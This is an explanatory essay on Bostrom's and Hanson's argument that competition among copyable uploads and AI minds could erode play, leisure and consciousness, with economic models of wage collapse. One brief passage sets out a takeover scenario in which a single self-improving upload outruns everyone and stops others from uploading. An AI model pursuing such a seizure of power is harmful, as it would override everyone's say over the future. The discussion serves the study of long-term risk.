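# Competing uploads and outsourced minds: an early argument that AI-era evolution could eliminate what humans value

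## The scenario and the papers that set it out

Competition among minds that run on computers could, over a long enough time, eliminate consciousness, play and most of what people value, even without a war or a hostile machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument between 2001 and 2004, building on a 1994 article by the economist Robin Hanson about the economics of copyable minds. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) outlines the argument briefly in an appendix, and *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) is a full book chapter on it.

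In this scenario, engineers learn to copy a person's mind from the brain into a computer. The mind can then duplicate itself about as fast as a computer can copy a file, and some people choose to make a great many copies. All the copies need computing power, which is limited. Those who work without pause earn more than those who make time for music or friends, so they can run more copies. Some also stop doing parts of their own thinking and buy it from specialised programs that are better at arithmetic, language or even personal decisions. Those who refuse fall a little further behind with each such step. Eventually nearly everything belongs to agents that never play and perhaps no longer experience anything, and this can happen without anyone seizing power or meaning harm.

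Bostrom describes two versions of the scenario. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", the trade in mental functions goes so far that no conscious being remains, and a rich, technically brilliant society continues with nobody in it to benefit. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but spend their lives on drudgery, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind on silicon and a mind made of neurons, so the replacement of biological humans by machines is not the loss he has in mind. In his view, the first world would be worthless because it lacks machines that are conscious and whose welfare matters.

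### What an upload is

An upload, or emulation, is a mind created by copying the structure and local workings of one particular brain onto a computer. In the procedure Bostrom describes, technicians freeze the brain, slice it and scan each slice at high resolution. Image-processing software then builds a three-dimensional map of the neurons, the synapses that join them and the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer simulates the mapped network, using mathematical models of how its basic components behave.

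*Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), defines "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". If x(t) is the state of a brain at time t, I is its input, and f is the rule that determines its next state, then x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, within some tolerance, while an emulation must also run on the same rule f, up to a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there is none.

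Sandberg and Bostrom also hold that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they had a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change. This fits the order of events in the evolutionary scenario, where people copy whole minds first and only later learn to take them apart and sell the pieces. However, the roadmap depends on "scale separation", meaning that some level of detail exists, coarser than single atoms, below which the finer workings do not affect behaviour. If no such level exists, brain emulation is infeasible. Most participants in a 2007 workshop in Oxford guessed that this level lies somewhere between networks of individually firing neurons and the chemistry inside them.

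In the 2002 paper, Bostrom defines a successful upload as one that preserves the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. In the roadmap, he and Sandberg list subjective experience among the success criteria but set it aside as too hard to test. The evolutionary argument starts from the generous assumption that the first uploads are conscious, and attributes the harm to the competition that follows.

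No one has come close to uploading a human. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, but that no method has yet recorded every spike of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it had joined a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?"), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the layout of the model's wiring and the number of contacts come from the map measured in the animal. Another model predicted which chemical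 each synapse uses, and the firing thresholds and time constants are the same for every neuron. After a later wave of viral fly-brain demonstrations, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. Even Asimov Press' optimistic essay *Building Brains on a Computer* puts a human emulation decades away.

That distance matters less than it might seem, because the argument doesn't require the competing minds to have begun as brain scans. In the 2002 appendix, Bostrom discusses uploads and machine intelligences together because both can copy themselves.

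### Existential risk and its four categories

The 2002 paper sorts risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how severely (endurable or terminal). For example, car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), a history of the study of existential risk, Beard and Torres date the start of the unified field to this paper and consider its definition perhaps the most canonical to date.

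The evolutionary scenario falls under only the second half of that definition, because intelligent life survives in it and may become more capable than ever. Bostrom's four categories of existential disaster allow for such cases. Three of them refer to "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings whose minds, bodies and lifespans have been greatly enhanced by technology.

| Category | What happens | An example from the 2002 paper |
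|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or intent | All-out nuclear war |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity | A society that has used up the easily reached resources cannot climb back after a collapse |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable | A single self-improving upload takes over |
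| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then drifts gradually and irrevocably until the things we value are gone or almost gone | Evolutionary competition erodes our potential or our core values |

The names echo the end of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". Beard and Torres trace the emphasis on unrealised potential to transhumanism, the view that humanity should use technology to overcome its biological limits, and to a utilitarianism that counts the welfare of every future being. A reader who shares neither view may doubt that a crunch is always a catastrophe, since people might live contentedly without ever becoming posthuman. That doubt applies less to the whimper, because someone who isn't a transhumanist can still think that a world without love, humour or anyone to feel them would be terrible.

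Uploads figure in both of the last two rows, but the two scenarios differ in almost everything else. In the shriek, the danger is that one upload gains too much power. It improves its own intelligence, uses the improvement to find further improvements, and reaches superhuman ability while everyone else remains at a roughly human level. It can then stop others from uploading, and if it does, the future reflects the preferences of one egoist. This scenario requires the runaway process to be sudden. Evolutionary erosion, the whimper, requires neither a sudden leap nor a villain. Many agents compete, none has enough power to control the rest or change the rules, and the result may be one that few of them wanted.

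Bostrom lists evolutionary erosion first among the whimpers. He says his lists roughly rank risks by probability, but the only other whimpers are conquest or destruction by an extraterrestrial civilisation and a catch-all for the unforeseen. His subjective opinion is that the chance of existential disaster of any kind is at least 25 percent. He gives no separate figure for evolutionary erosion, but calls it "a weighty concern" for long-term strategy. The process might take very long, but choices made soon could put civilisation on a track that leads to it, and the competition could prove difficult or impossible to halt once it is under way.

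### Drafts, chapter and revision

Bostrom presented an early version of the risk paper in Palo Alto in April 2001 and circulated a draft of the evolution paper the following month. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the peer-reviewed risk paper in March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale. That paper's appendix sets out the evolutionary argument in eleven links, which he offers as "something like a suggestive narrative" and not as a rigorous proof. The full evolution paper came out in 2004 as a chapter of *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection edited by Charles Tandy.

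The text on Bostrom's website is a later revision. It cites works from 2006 to 2009, mentions a 2009 reprint, and describes the 2004 chapter as an earlier version in a closing note, so any given sentence may date from 2004 or from several years later. The 2002 appendix is more reliable evidence of what he had said early on. It already contains most of the argument: fast copying, the disadvantage of unproductive pastimes, the role of property rights, the use of taxes to favour the threatened types, and the need for coordination. It also raises the possibility that the successful activities of the future will involve no consciousness, but it doesn't include the trade in mental modules. In 2002 Bostrom calls the agents who spend resources on unproductive activities "hobbyists"; in the longer paper he mostly calls them "eudaemonic agents", meaning agents that stay conscious and pursue some things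 for their own sake.

### The Panglossian view

In the longer paper, Bostrom challenges what he calls the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, the past gives good reason to expect that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will keep leading somewhere desirable. Life on Earth began with simple replicators and went on to produce animals, minds, language and science, and the last few centuries have brought longer lives and far greater wealth.

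The first of his two replies is that the record may owe a great deal to luck, and that we would be badly placed to notice. If life arose on many planets and died out on 99.9 percent of them before observers evolved, every observer would still live on one of the lucky planets and look back on an unbroken ascent. Observers would see the same thing if the ascent were nearly inevitable everywhere. Given that observers exist, they are certain to look back on a rise from simple life to themselves under either hypothesis, so seeing one doesn't change the odds between the two. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions for making an observation filter what the observer can see.

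The reasoning has limits, some of which he states. It works only if there are enough planets for observers to appear somewhere even when the odds on each are poor. He allows that a closer study of evolutionary history might get around the filter. His wording varies in strength, from "very limited" evidential value in the 2002 appendix to no support "at all" in the longer paper. The filter covers only the steps that observers needed in order to exist. People could already have wondered about their origins in the thirteenth century, so their existence as observers did not depend on the gains in health and income since then.

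The other reply covers that gap, and most of the longer paper depends on it. Even if the past ascent was close to inevitable, the forces behind it need not keep pushing in the same direction. Evolution favours whatever spreads. For a time that included creatures who think, feel and play, but if conditions change, other things could spread instead, and complexity could keep increasing while everything worthwhile disappeared.

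### How much Bostrom claims, and on what premises

Bostrom writes that the dystopian course may or may not be the default, and that there is "no strong reason either for or against" assuming so. His stated aim is to replace confidence with agnosticism. He does claim that if competition would by default lead to such a future, then only globally coordinated control over evolution could avoid it in the long run. He treats which policies make sense now as a further question, since a power able to exercise that control might also become a permanent tyranny.

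So a critic who shows only that the bad outcome is uncertain has not refuted Bostrom. But agnosticism is easy to defend, and a possibility needs some appreciable probability before anyone should plan around it. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom goes further than in the later text and says that this whimper appears to have "significant probability", but he does not show how he arrived at that.

The first of the eleven links restates the reply to the Panglossian view. The others reduce to five premises:

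1. Copying is fast. A human generation takes at least about a decade and a half, whereas software minds can reproduce almost at once if they have the resources, so selection among them could be very quick.
2. Valued traits cost fitness, where fitness means how fast a type of agent spreads relative to others, whether by birth, copying or the growth of its wealth. Agents who devote resources to unproductive pastimes spread more slowly than agents who do not.
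3. Competition is unregulated. No authority alters the rewards so that the valued traits pay. Bostrom leaves this mostly implicit, but the outcome depends on it.
4. The losers lose resources or share. Either their possessions dwindle until they die out, or they keep what they have and become an ever smaller part of the whole.
5. Only coordination at the top can stop it, through what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A society that protected its hobbyists alone would fall behind those that did not.

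The premise of fast copying affects when the outcome would arrive more than what it would be. Bostrom thinks that even biological humans, if technology and society stood still, would probably evolve a stronger drive to have children, but only over many generations. The premise about coordination concerns the remedy, and the disaster could happen whether or not it is true. The argument depends most on the claim that valued traits reduce fitness, for which Bostrom has no measurements. He grants that play must have been adaptive for our ancestors, or it would not have evolved, but argues that nothing guarantees it will be adaptive under conditions they never faced.

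## How cheap copying would bring back natural selection

Most people have fewer children than they could support. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, yet few men feel any urge to do so. Our ancestors left descendants because they wanted sex and cared for the babies that followed, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that the desires people inherited no longer maximise fitness in the world they live in.

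Selection would probably close the gap in time by favouring a stronger wish for children, an instinctive dislike of birth control or, perhaps fastest, a culture that prizes large families. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, already average about nine children per woman. For now, humans breed too slowly for this to matter much. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, judged that the world was changing too fast for Darwinian evolution to catch up. He expected economic growth, if it kept accelerating, to outpace the fastest rate at which people can have babies. He allowed that people also take on values from outside the family, which could slow a drift towards more children, but he argued that openness to outside ideas can itself pass from parent to child, so selection would act on that too.

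Incomes have risen because of this lag, since the economy must grow faster than the population for average income to rise. The economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834) argued that better pay would lead workers to raise more surviving children, whose competition would push pay down again. The result is a Malthusian condition, in which average income is at about subsistence. Bostrom thinks two centuries of rising living standards are consistent with this argument and show only that people have lacked the desire and the biology to multiply as fast as production. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from a training institute in Vienna, describes the same history in terms of which inputs an economy can make more of. Before industry, workers were easy to replace and land was the bottleneck. In the industrial age, machines became the reproducible input and workers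 became the bottleneck. With advanced AI, labour would become reproducible again.

### The contract lawyer

Uploads would end the lag, because a copy needs neither childhood nor schooling. Hanson considers an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would have her training but start without any of these. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. The copy needs no savings, because it can borrow the price of its new brain and body and repay the loan from its wages.

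Hanson states in words a condition that can be written as w > m + rC, where w is the yearly wage, m the lowest income at which the copy would be glad to exist, C the price of the hardware and r the interest rate. Another copy is worth making as long as this holds. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, which lowers the wage. With invented figures of $5,000 for m, $20,000 for C and 5 percent for r, the lawyer would keep copying herself until the wage fell to $6,000.

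Even if most uploads refused to reason like this, it would make little difference. As long as there are too many willing copiers to collude to keep pay up, wages in the trade fall to about the lowest that any one of them accepts. The number of lawyers rises, but many other lawyers lose their work, and copies of one woman make up a large part of the profession. The same would then happen in trades where no upload has any training, since copies could borrow money to learn them. Hanson expects some obstacles. Newcomers learn most jobs by working beside others, which takes time, and near-identical minds may do badly at creative work. Early uploads without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs sooner than janitors'.

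The expansion stops when almost no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage, or when uploads are so poor that a further cut would damage their work by more than it saved. If values stayed as they are, Hanson says, it would end early because most people are unwilling to live at subsistence. But as wages drop, only uploads who value life even when it is hard keep copying themselves, and copies of the few most extreme volunteers soon make up most of the population. Copies inherit their parent's values far more reliably than children do, which strengthens the selection. Lenders would speed it up further because they want borrowers who will repay, so they would seek out capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values" and finance copies of them.

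The wages in this argument are per unit of product, so a brilliant upload with ordinary tastes could still beat a meek, slow one. Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour the uploads who earn the highest long-term return for their lineage, whether by investing in copies, in skills or even in rest. Those who copied themselves for the joy of it would multiply for a while, then run short of money and fall behind.

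Selection would also favour a relaxed attitude to death. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of a large payoff and will otherwise go bankrupt and lose its hardware. An upload who regards that loss as no worse than forgetting a drunken party will take the chance, and many others won't. Hanson thinks the wish to raise children might be the hardest value to change, although children would be a poor investment compared with trained adults.

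### Copies against resources

Bostrom's version of the argument rests on growth rates. He writes that an upload population could double in days or less, and no economy could keep up. A welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all copy freely would soon go bankrupt. Expansion into space would not help for long, because unchecked copying grows exponentially, as e^t, where t is time. A civilisation expanding as a sphere at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate of about t², according to Bostrom's footnote, so its total resources would grow only as about t³.

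Suppose that one upload and its copies double in number every ten days. After a year there are about 97 billion of them, and each further year multiplies their number by 97 billion again. The volume of the sphere grows eightfold during the second year, but only by a third during the eleventh.

Doubling in days is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, however, because each copy needs a computer, which somebody has to build. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which investors buy machines that can replace workers whenever doing so is profitable. With settings he considers conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years, world output doubles every 16 years without such machines and every 18 months with them. Wages fall with computer prices, halving every two years. The number of workers, human and machine together, must then grow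 at the growth rate of output plus the rate at which wages fall. That is about 80 percent a year, so the number doubles roughly every ten months. This is far slower than Bostrom's figure, but the Malthusian conclusion only requires the number of minds to grow faster than output, and in this model it does.

### How long one type takes to replace another

Population growth changes a population's makeup only if one type grows faster than another. If the growth rates of two types differ by a constant amount Δr, the ratio of the faster type's share to the slower type's share grows as e^(Δr·t). Going from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent raises this ratio from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so the change takes 9.19/Δr. With an advantage of 1 percent a year, that is about 919 years. With an advantage of 1 percent a day, it is about 919 days,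 or two and a half years.

Starting out rare does not delay the faster type much. A type that begins as one in a million takes 18.4/Δr to reach 99 percent of the population, only twice as long as one that begins at 1 percent, so Hanson's argument requires just a few willing copiers. The formula also explains why selection among humans seems to have stopped. Bostrom cites a twin study in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 percent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. Even if daughters fully inherited that advantage, which is unrealistic, a group would take about 50 generations to grow from 1 percent to 99 percent of the population.

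The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant and that nobody changes type. The first assumption is doubtful in Hanson's own scenario, where a successful lineage adds so many workers to its trade that its wages fall, so its advantage may shrink as it spreads. The formula also covers only shares, and a type whose share falls may lose nothing in absolute terms.

### Changing before losing

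Agents who foresee this outcome may change before selection acts. Bostrom imagines powers that devote resources to valued but unproductive activities and realise that more single-minded rivals will overtake them. They may cut back on those activities at once, producing results that selection would have taken a long time to produce. Hanson's closing advice in 1994 encourages something similar. He says that anyone hoping to become one of the highly copied uploads should ask how much they value life when it is "hard and alien", and that his readers might start teaching themselves and their children new habits.

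Foresight doesn't always push in this direction. An agent that values music for its own sake gains nothing by giving it up to stay competitive, because that would bring about the loss it feared. The anticipatory effect should be strong only among agents that want survival or influence more than what they sacrifice, or that believe they can return to it later. Governments facing a faster-growing rival may well fit that description, and individuals perhaps less often. Bostrom describes the effect in a few sentences and does not say how common such agents would be.

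### Whether uploads come first, and whether copies vary

Hanson's main condition, stated in his title, is that uploads come before human-level AI designed from scratch. He assumed that designing such intelligence would prove harder than copying it, an impression based on his nine years in AI research, and he expected the upload era to end if such AI arrived at competitive prices. That order of events now looks doubtful. Even optimists put a human emulation decades away, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can, might be 5 to 20 years away.

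Copying would still be cheap if AI systems came before uploads, since Hanson's growth model covers any machine that can do a worker's job, but values would be selected differently. An upload starts with a human's values, and the lenders in the 1994 story choose among existing people. An AI system, by contrast, gets its dispositions from designers and training, and customers choose among products. Which dispositions spread then depends on what buyers will pay for, so the process looks more like breeding farm animals than natural selection.

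Selection also requires variation. Bostrom expects uploads to vary even though they could prevent copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. People differ to begin with, and some would gladly make many copies and give up leisure. Minds also change as they learn, mature, pick up ideas and install enhancements, with effects that nobody can fully predict.

Hanson argues that once the most willing volunteers have taken over, values can change only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances, though he suspects that members of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from one another. So the first round of selection should be very quick, since it only has to find and copy the person most willing to work for little. Later rounds should be slower because they require people more willing than that, whom exact copying cannot produce. Eliminating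 every valued activity would probably require these later changes in values, and neither Hanson nor Bostrom estimates how long they would take.

### Whether the law would allow it

In 1994 Hanson expected voters to react fiercely against "machine-people" who undercut their wages, and governments to restrict or ban copying. He doubted that these restrictions would last, because without a world government or strong treaties some country would allow copying anyway, and people might use encryption to copy themselves in secret. He thought it better to tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose out.

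Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, argued over how much the law could do. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had called the 1994 article a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which he edited, assembled the debate from emails the two men exchanged in 2006. Hughes held that if competition selects for diligent drones, legislatures can change what it selects for. They could limit how often uploads copy themselves, cap the working week at 50 hours and require every upload to spend at least 30 percent of its processing time on unpaid pursuits of its own. Hanson replied that he had not recommended an unregulated world. He said economists usually model a case with little regulation first and then vary the regulation, and that he had done only the first part.

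He doubted that such laws would work. Suppose the hardware for one upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. John Smith, an upload, starts a business that needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, he pays $1,000,000 a year. If he staffs the firm with copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies presumably won't complain. To catch him, inspectors might have to examine every computer capable of running uploads efficiently. Governments would also have to prevent "free wage zones" abroad, which would require global governance. Hughes agreed on that last point.

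Hanson concluded from such incentives that regulation could hardly raise upload wages to more than ten times the unregulated level. He offered no calculation for the factor of ten, and the example depends heavily on the loyalty of the copies. He had written in his 1994 article that some families of copies might fight constantly, and a worker earning a hundredth of the legal wage has a reason to call the inspectors. Hughes also pointed out that the cost of surveillance should fall, much as automatic trackers could catch speeding drivers without more police. Still, both men accepted that any policy that greatly raised upload wages would keep most possible uploads from existing. They disagreed about whether that would be a loss, which depends on whether a poor upload's life is good.

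In a comment printed with the debate, the novelist David Brin proposed changing the environment rather than the wage. He wrote that creatures in a simple environment, like the early sea, do best by producing masses of offspring. Designers could make a virtual world complex and somewhat dangerous, so that investing carefully in a few descendants worked better. He offered this as a thought experiment, and it leaves open who would stop rival operators from running simpler, more productive worlds.

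### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Recent models of full automation test the Malthusian part of the argument without assuming uploads. They do not test the selection of values, because none includes workers who differ in what they want and pass those wants on to their copies.

Korinek and Suh divide human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. If there is no limit to how much computation human tasks can require, and enough tasks require a great deal, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines will eventually be able to do every task. Labour and machines then earn the same return for the same work, and wages collapse however much people save. Wages can collapse earlier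 if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. In simulations that reach full automation after 20 or five years, output grows about ten times faster than under business as usual, but wages collapse. Korinek and Suh find that a society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why falling wages might end up too low to feed a person. He uses a standard production function, Y = A·L^a·K^b, in which Y is output, A technology, L labour and K capital. In a competitive market the wage equals the output added by one more unit of labour, a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. If labour and capital both grow by a factor c, the wage is multiplied by c^(a+b−1). When a + b = 1, the wage doesn't change. But if production also needs land or energy whose supply can't grow, a + b is less than 1 and the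 wage falls. In an invented example with a + b = 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would halve the wage, and technology would have to double to offset the fall.

Barnett thinks innovation could win this race for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which he considers physically implausible. In an economy of humans, wages below subsistence correct themselves because workers die and labour becomes scarce. With machines that do the same work on less energy, wages could stay below human subsistence. Barnett is not reassured by the argument that humans would keep a comparative advantage in something, because comparative advantage guarantees that trade benefits both sides but not that the pay buys enough food. He puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at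 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100, though these are guesses and not results of the equations.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder result from a different assumption about scarcity. In his model, a worker ends up earning at most the value of the computing power that could replicate her work. That value stays bounded while total computing power grows, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce as they did before and earn their old wages. In competitive markets, no such move can raise output, so the group must already be contributing, and earning, at least as much where it is.

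The proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If the AGI-free zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the machines for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, whereas Barnett expects physical constraints to eventually limit that supply. So they disagree less about what AI can do than about whether land and energy stay scarce, a condition Malthus's argument depended on.

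The outlook may be better over a shorter horizon. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation and a lower labour share would now raise average wages, though perhaps with more inequality. That result assumes constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), which Barnett expects to fail once fixed resources run short.

Barnett stresses that low wages alone would not make people poor, because they could live on dividends, government support or charity. Hanson similarly wrote in his 1994 article that humans who held shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still grow richer, provided that the uploads repaid their loans and the law let investors collect.

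## Selection for work over leisure and play

An upload on a subsistence wage pays for its hardware by the hour, whether it works or plays. In Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, uploads stay conscious, but those who only work outcompete those who play, until play becomes rare or disappears. Bostrom lists other things that could be lost: humour, love, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, literature, scientific discovery, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. He suggests that much of the meaning of human life depends on enjoying such things for their own sake.

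People debating the scenario often conflate three questions: whether leisure would survive the competition, whether the work would feel good, and whether a life of enjoyed work would lack anything of value. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, an upload with no leisure could still enjoy all of its work.

### Why play once paid

Bostrom points out that our ancestors in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, already did many apparently useless things, such as dancing. They lived under the conditions that shaped human desires, so a recent mismatch between desires and conditions can't explain this behavior. Contraception did create such a mismatch, which explains why people now have fewer children than they could.

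Researchers disagree about why animals play. According to one account in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, play is a by-product of behaviour that is useful in other ways. Dolphins, for example, blow nets of bubbles to catch fish, and may keep blowing bubbles when there are no fish. Another account is that play signals fitness, since it uses energy that a hungry or sick animal can't easily spare. In *Modeling play*, Pellis, Burghardt and colleagues doubt that play has any single adaptive value. Few kinds of animals play, which suggests that play evolved several times, and some forms may have no function, especially when they first appear.

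These accounts give little assurance that leisure and play would last among uploads. A by-product lasts only while removing it would be a greater disadvantage than keeping it, and a signal lasts only while somebody responds to it. Neither condition is certain to hold among uploads.

### Whether display would keep art alive

Costly signalling is the best reason to expect some art and play to survive. Many qualities that matter to others, such as health, intelligence, wealth, strong allies or readiness to fight, are hard to see directly. An animal can prove it has them by doing something that an animal without them could not do. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, and peahens evolved to prefer males who have one. Poetry and wit may work in the same way among people. If uploads also had to prove their qualities to one another, those who wrote poetry might win better jobs or allies,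 which would help poetry survive. Bostrom raises this objection and admits that it is hard to rule out, but he gives three reasons for doubting it.

He notes that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads can reproduce by copying. This reply doesn't cover displays meant for partners and rivals, who care about status and the quality of one's allies as much as lovers do. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book-length forecast of a society of uploads, or "ems", Hanson expects them to show off their abilities and their loyalty to their work teams, though he thinks they would invest less in showing off than people do now. He also told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that uploads would inherit mostly the same range of desires as humans, including some that no longer serve a function. Those desires could keep courtship going for a time, but selection would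 then work against it.

The second reason is that audits could replace displays as a way to prove one's qualities. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements and ownership certificates than on designer suits, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. This is the strongest objection to the hope that art would survive as a signal. An audit only has to be expensive to fake, so an honest client may pay very little for it, whereas a display must be expensive to make if it is to prove anything. Uploads would be unusually easy to test because others could run a copy in a simulated situation and watch what it did. Hanson expects uploads to suspect that any unusual experience might be such a test.

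But auditing has limits. It needs a trusted auditor who knows what to measure, and Hanson thinks uploads would use software to hide their feelings from outsiders. And people with excellent credit still buy expensive watches, because most of the people they want to impress will never see their accounts.

Bostrom's remaining reply is that a costly signal need not be valuable. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and young men sometimes prove their toughness through gang violence. Future signals might resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. Display is no less likely to survive for this reason, but its survival would not guarantee that anything valuable survives.

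The replies are enough to undermine confidence in a good outcome, which is Bostrom's modest aim. They do not show that art would disappear or address leisure that makes people better at their jobs.

### How much leisure would pay

Hanson's main defence of leisure is that rest makes people more productive. In 1994, he expected selection to eliminate only "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute proportionally to long-term productivity.

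If an upload spends a share ℓ of its running time at leisure and produces q(ℓ) per hour of work, its output per hour of running time is (1 − ℓ)·q(ℓ). Competition favours the ℓ that makes this largest. If rest does not raise output per hour of work, the best ℓ is zero. An upload that works nonstop gains by moving 1 percent of its time to leisure only if its output per hour of work rises by more than about 1 percent. An upload must fund any leisure beyond the best share from its wages. One that works half the time must earn two hours' running costs in every hour of work, while an equally productive rival that works three-quarters of the time can charge a third less and still cover its costs.

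Some leisure would survive selection for work because rest restores productivity. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes figures from Hanson's book showing that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by 1 percent per minute of rest. Fifty minutes of work would require a five-minute break, so breaks would take up roughly a tenth of the working day. Alexander feared that uploads would end up with no leisure. Hanson replied on his blog, in Overcoming Bias' *Age of Em Criticism*, that the book also cites research on which breaks and vacations maximise productivity.

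In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues more broadly that it makes more sense to adapt habits that evolved because they made our ancestors more competitive than to discard them and start again. A wandering mind neglects the task at hand but may notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help people form and keep those relationships.

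However, copying weakens this defence, because many workers can share the benefit of one rest. Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex gives two examples based on the book. A hospital could save a copy of a surgeon after a good night's sleep, run it until it tired, delete it and reload the saved copy, so the surgeon would never need another night's sleep. A firm could also give one upload a day's holiday, make a thousand copies of it and work each of them for 24 hours. Every copy would start work refreshed, but only one of the 1,001 days these minds lived through would be a day off.

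Hanson's own forecast partly fits this pattern. He expects most uploads at any one time to be "spurs", copies that split off from an upload to do a task of several hours, then end or retire to a much slower speed. Most uploads would remember plenty of recent leisure while working hard for half or more of their waking hours. These memories may affect a worker's productivity and mood, but they overstate how much leisure uploads actually have.

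Firms would face obstacles in taking copying this far. In a comment under a review on Econlib (2016), Hanson noted that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers, and that a firm would lose this knowledge if it always went back to an old copy. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Ronald Bailey doubts that spurs would accept being ended so calmly, since each would be fully aware and have its own identity.

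The move from foraging to farming is a partial precedent. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that farming replaced foraging partly because farmers lived more densely, which gave them an advantage in war. Farmers had more material comforts than foragers but less leisure, and spent less time on music and art. Competition had spread a less playful way of life, but farmers kept playing for thousands of years while most lived near subsistence.

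Whether uploads would keep playing depends on why farmers did. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that foragers had leisure because hunting longer would only have depleted the land, while farmers had idle seasons and religious days of rest. Uploads would have neither, so the reader expected their leisure to disappear except for forced, work-related play and the pastimes of the rich. Another participant found it implausible that religions everywhere had accidentally created leisure that would not otherwise have existed. The first reader's argument fits the formula better. People lose little by playing when an extra hour of work would produce almost nothing, but an upload with paying customers gives up a wage whenever it stops working.

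Hanson offers no assurance that leisure would survive in the long term. He says only that he cannot see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early era of uploads. He estimates that this era would last a year or two by the calendar but feel like several millennia to typical uploads. Bostrom also worries about what selection would produce afterwards, so leisure could survive the period Hanson describes and still disappear later.

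### Whether the work would feel good

Hanson's uploads are poor but comfortable. They work and play in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, cold, illness or grime, and most are copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the available jobs. These are workaholics with the ability and focus of Olympic medallists or heads of state. Each upload remembers agreeing to the purpose it was created for. Hanson concludes, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

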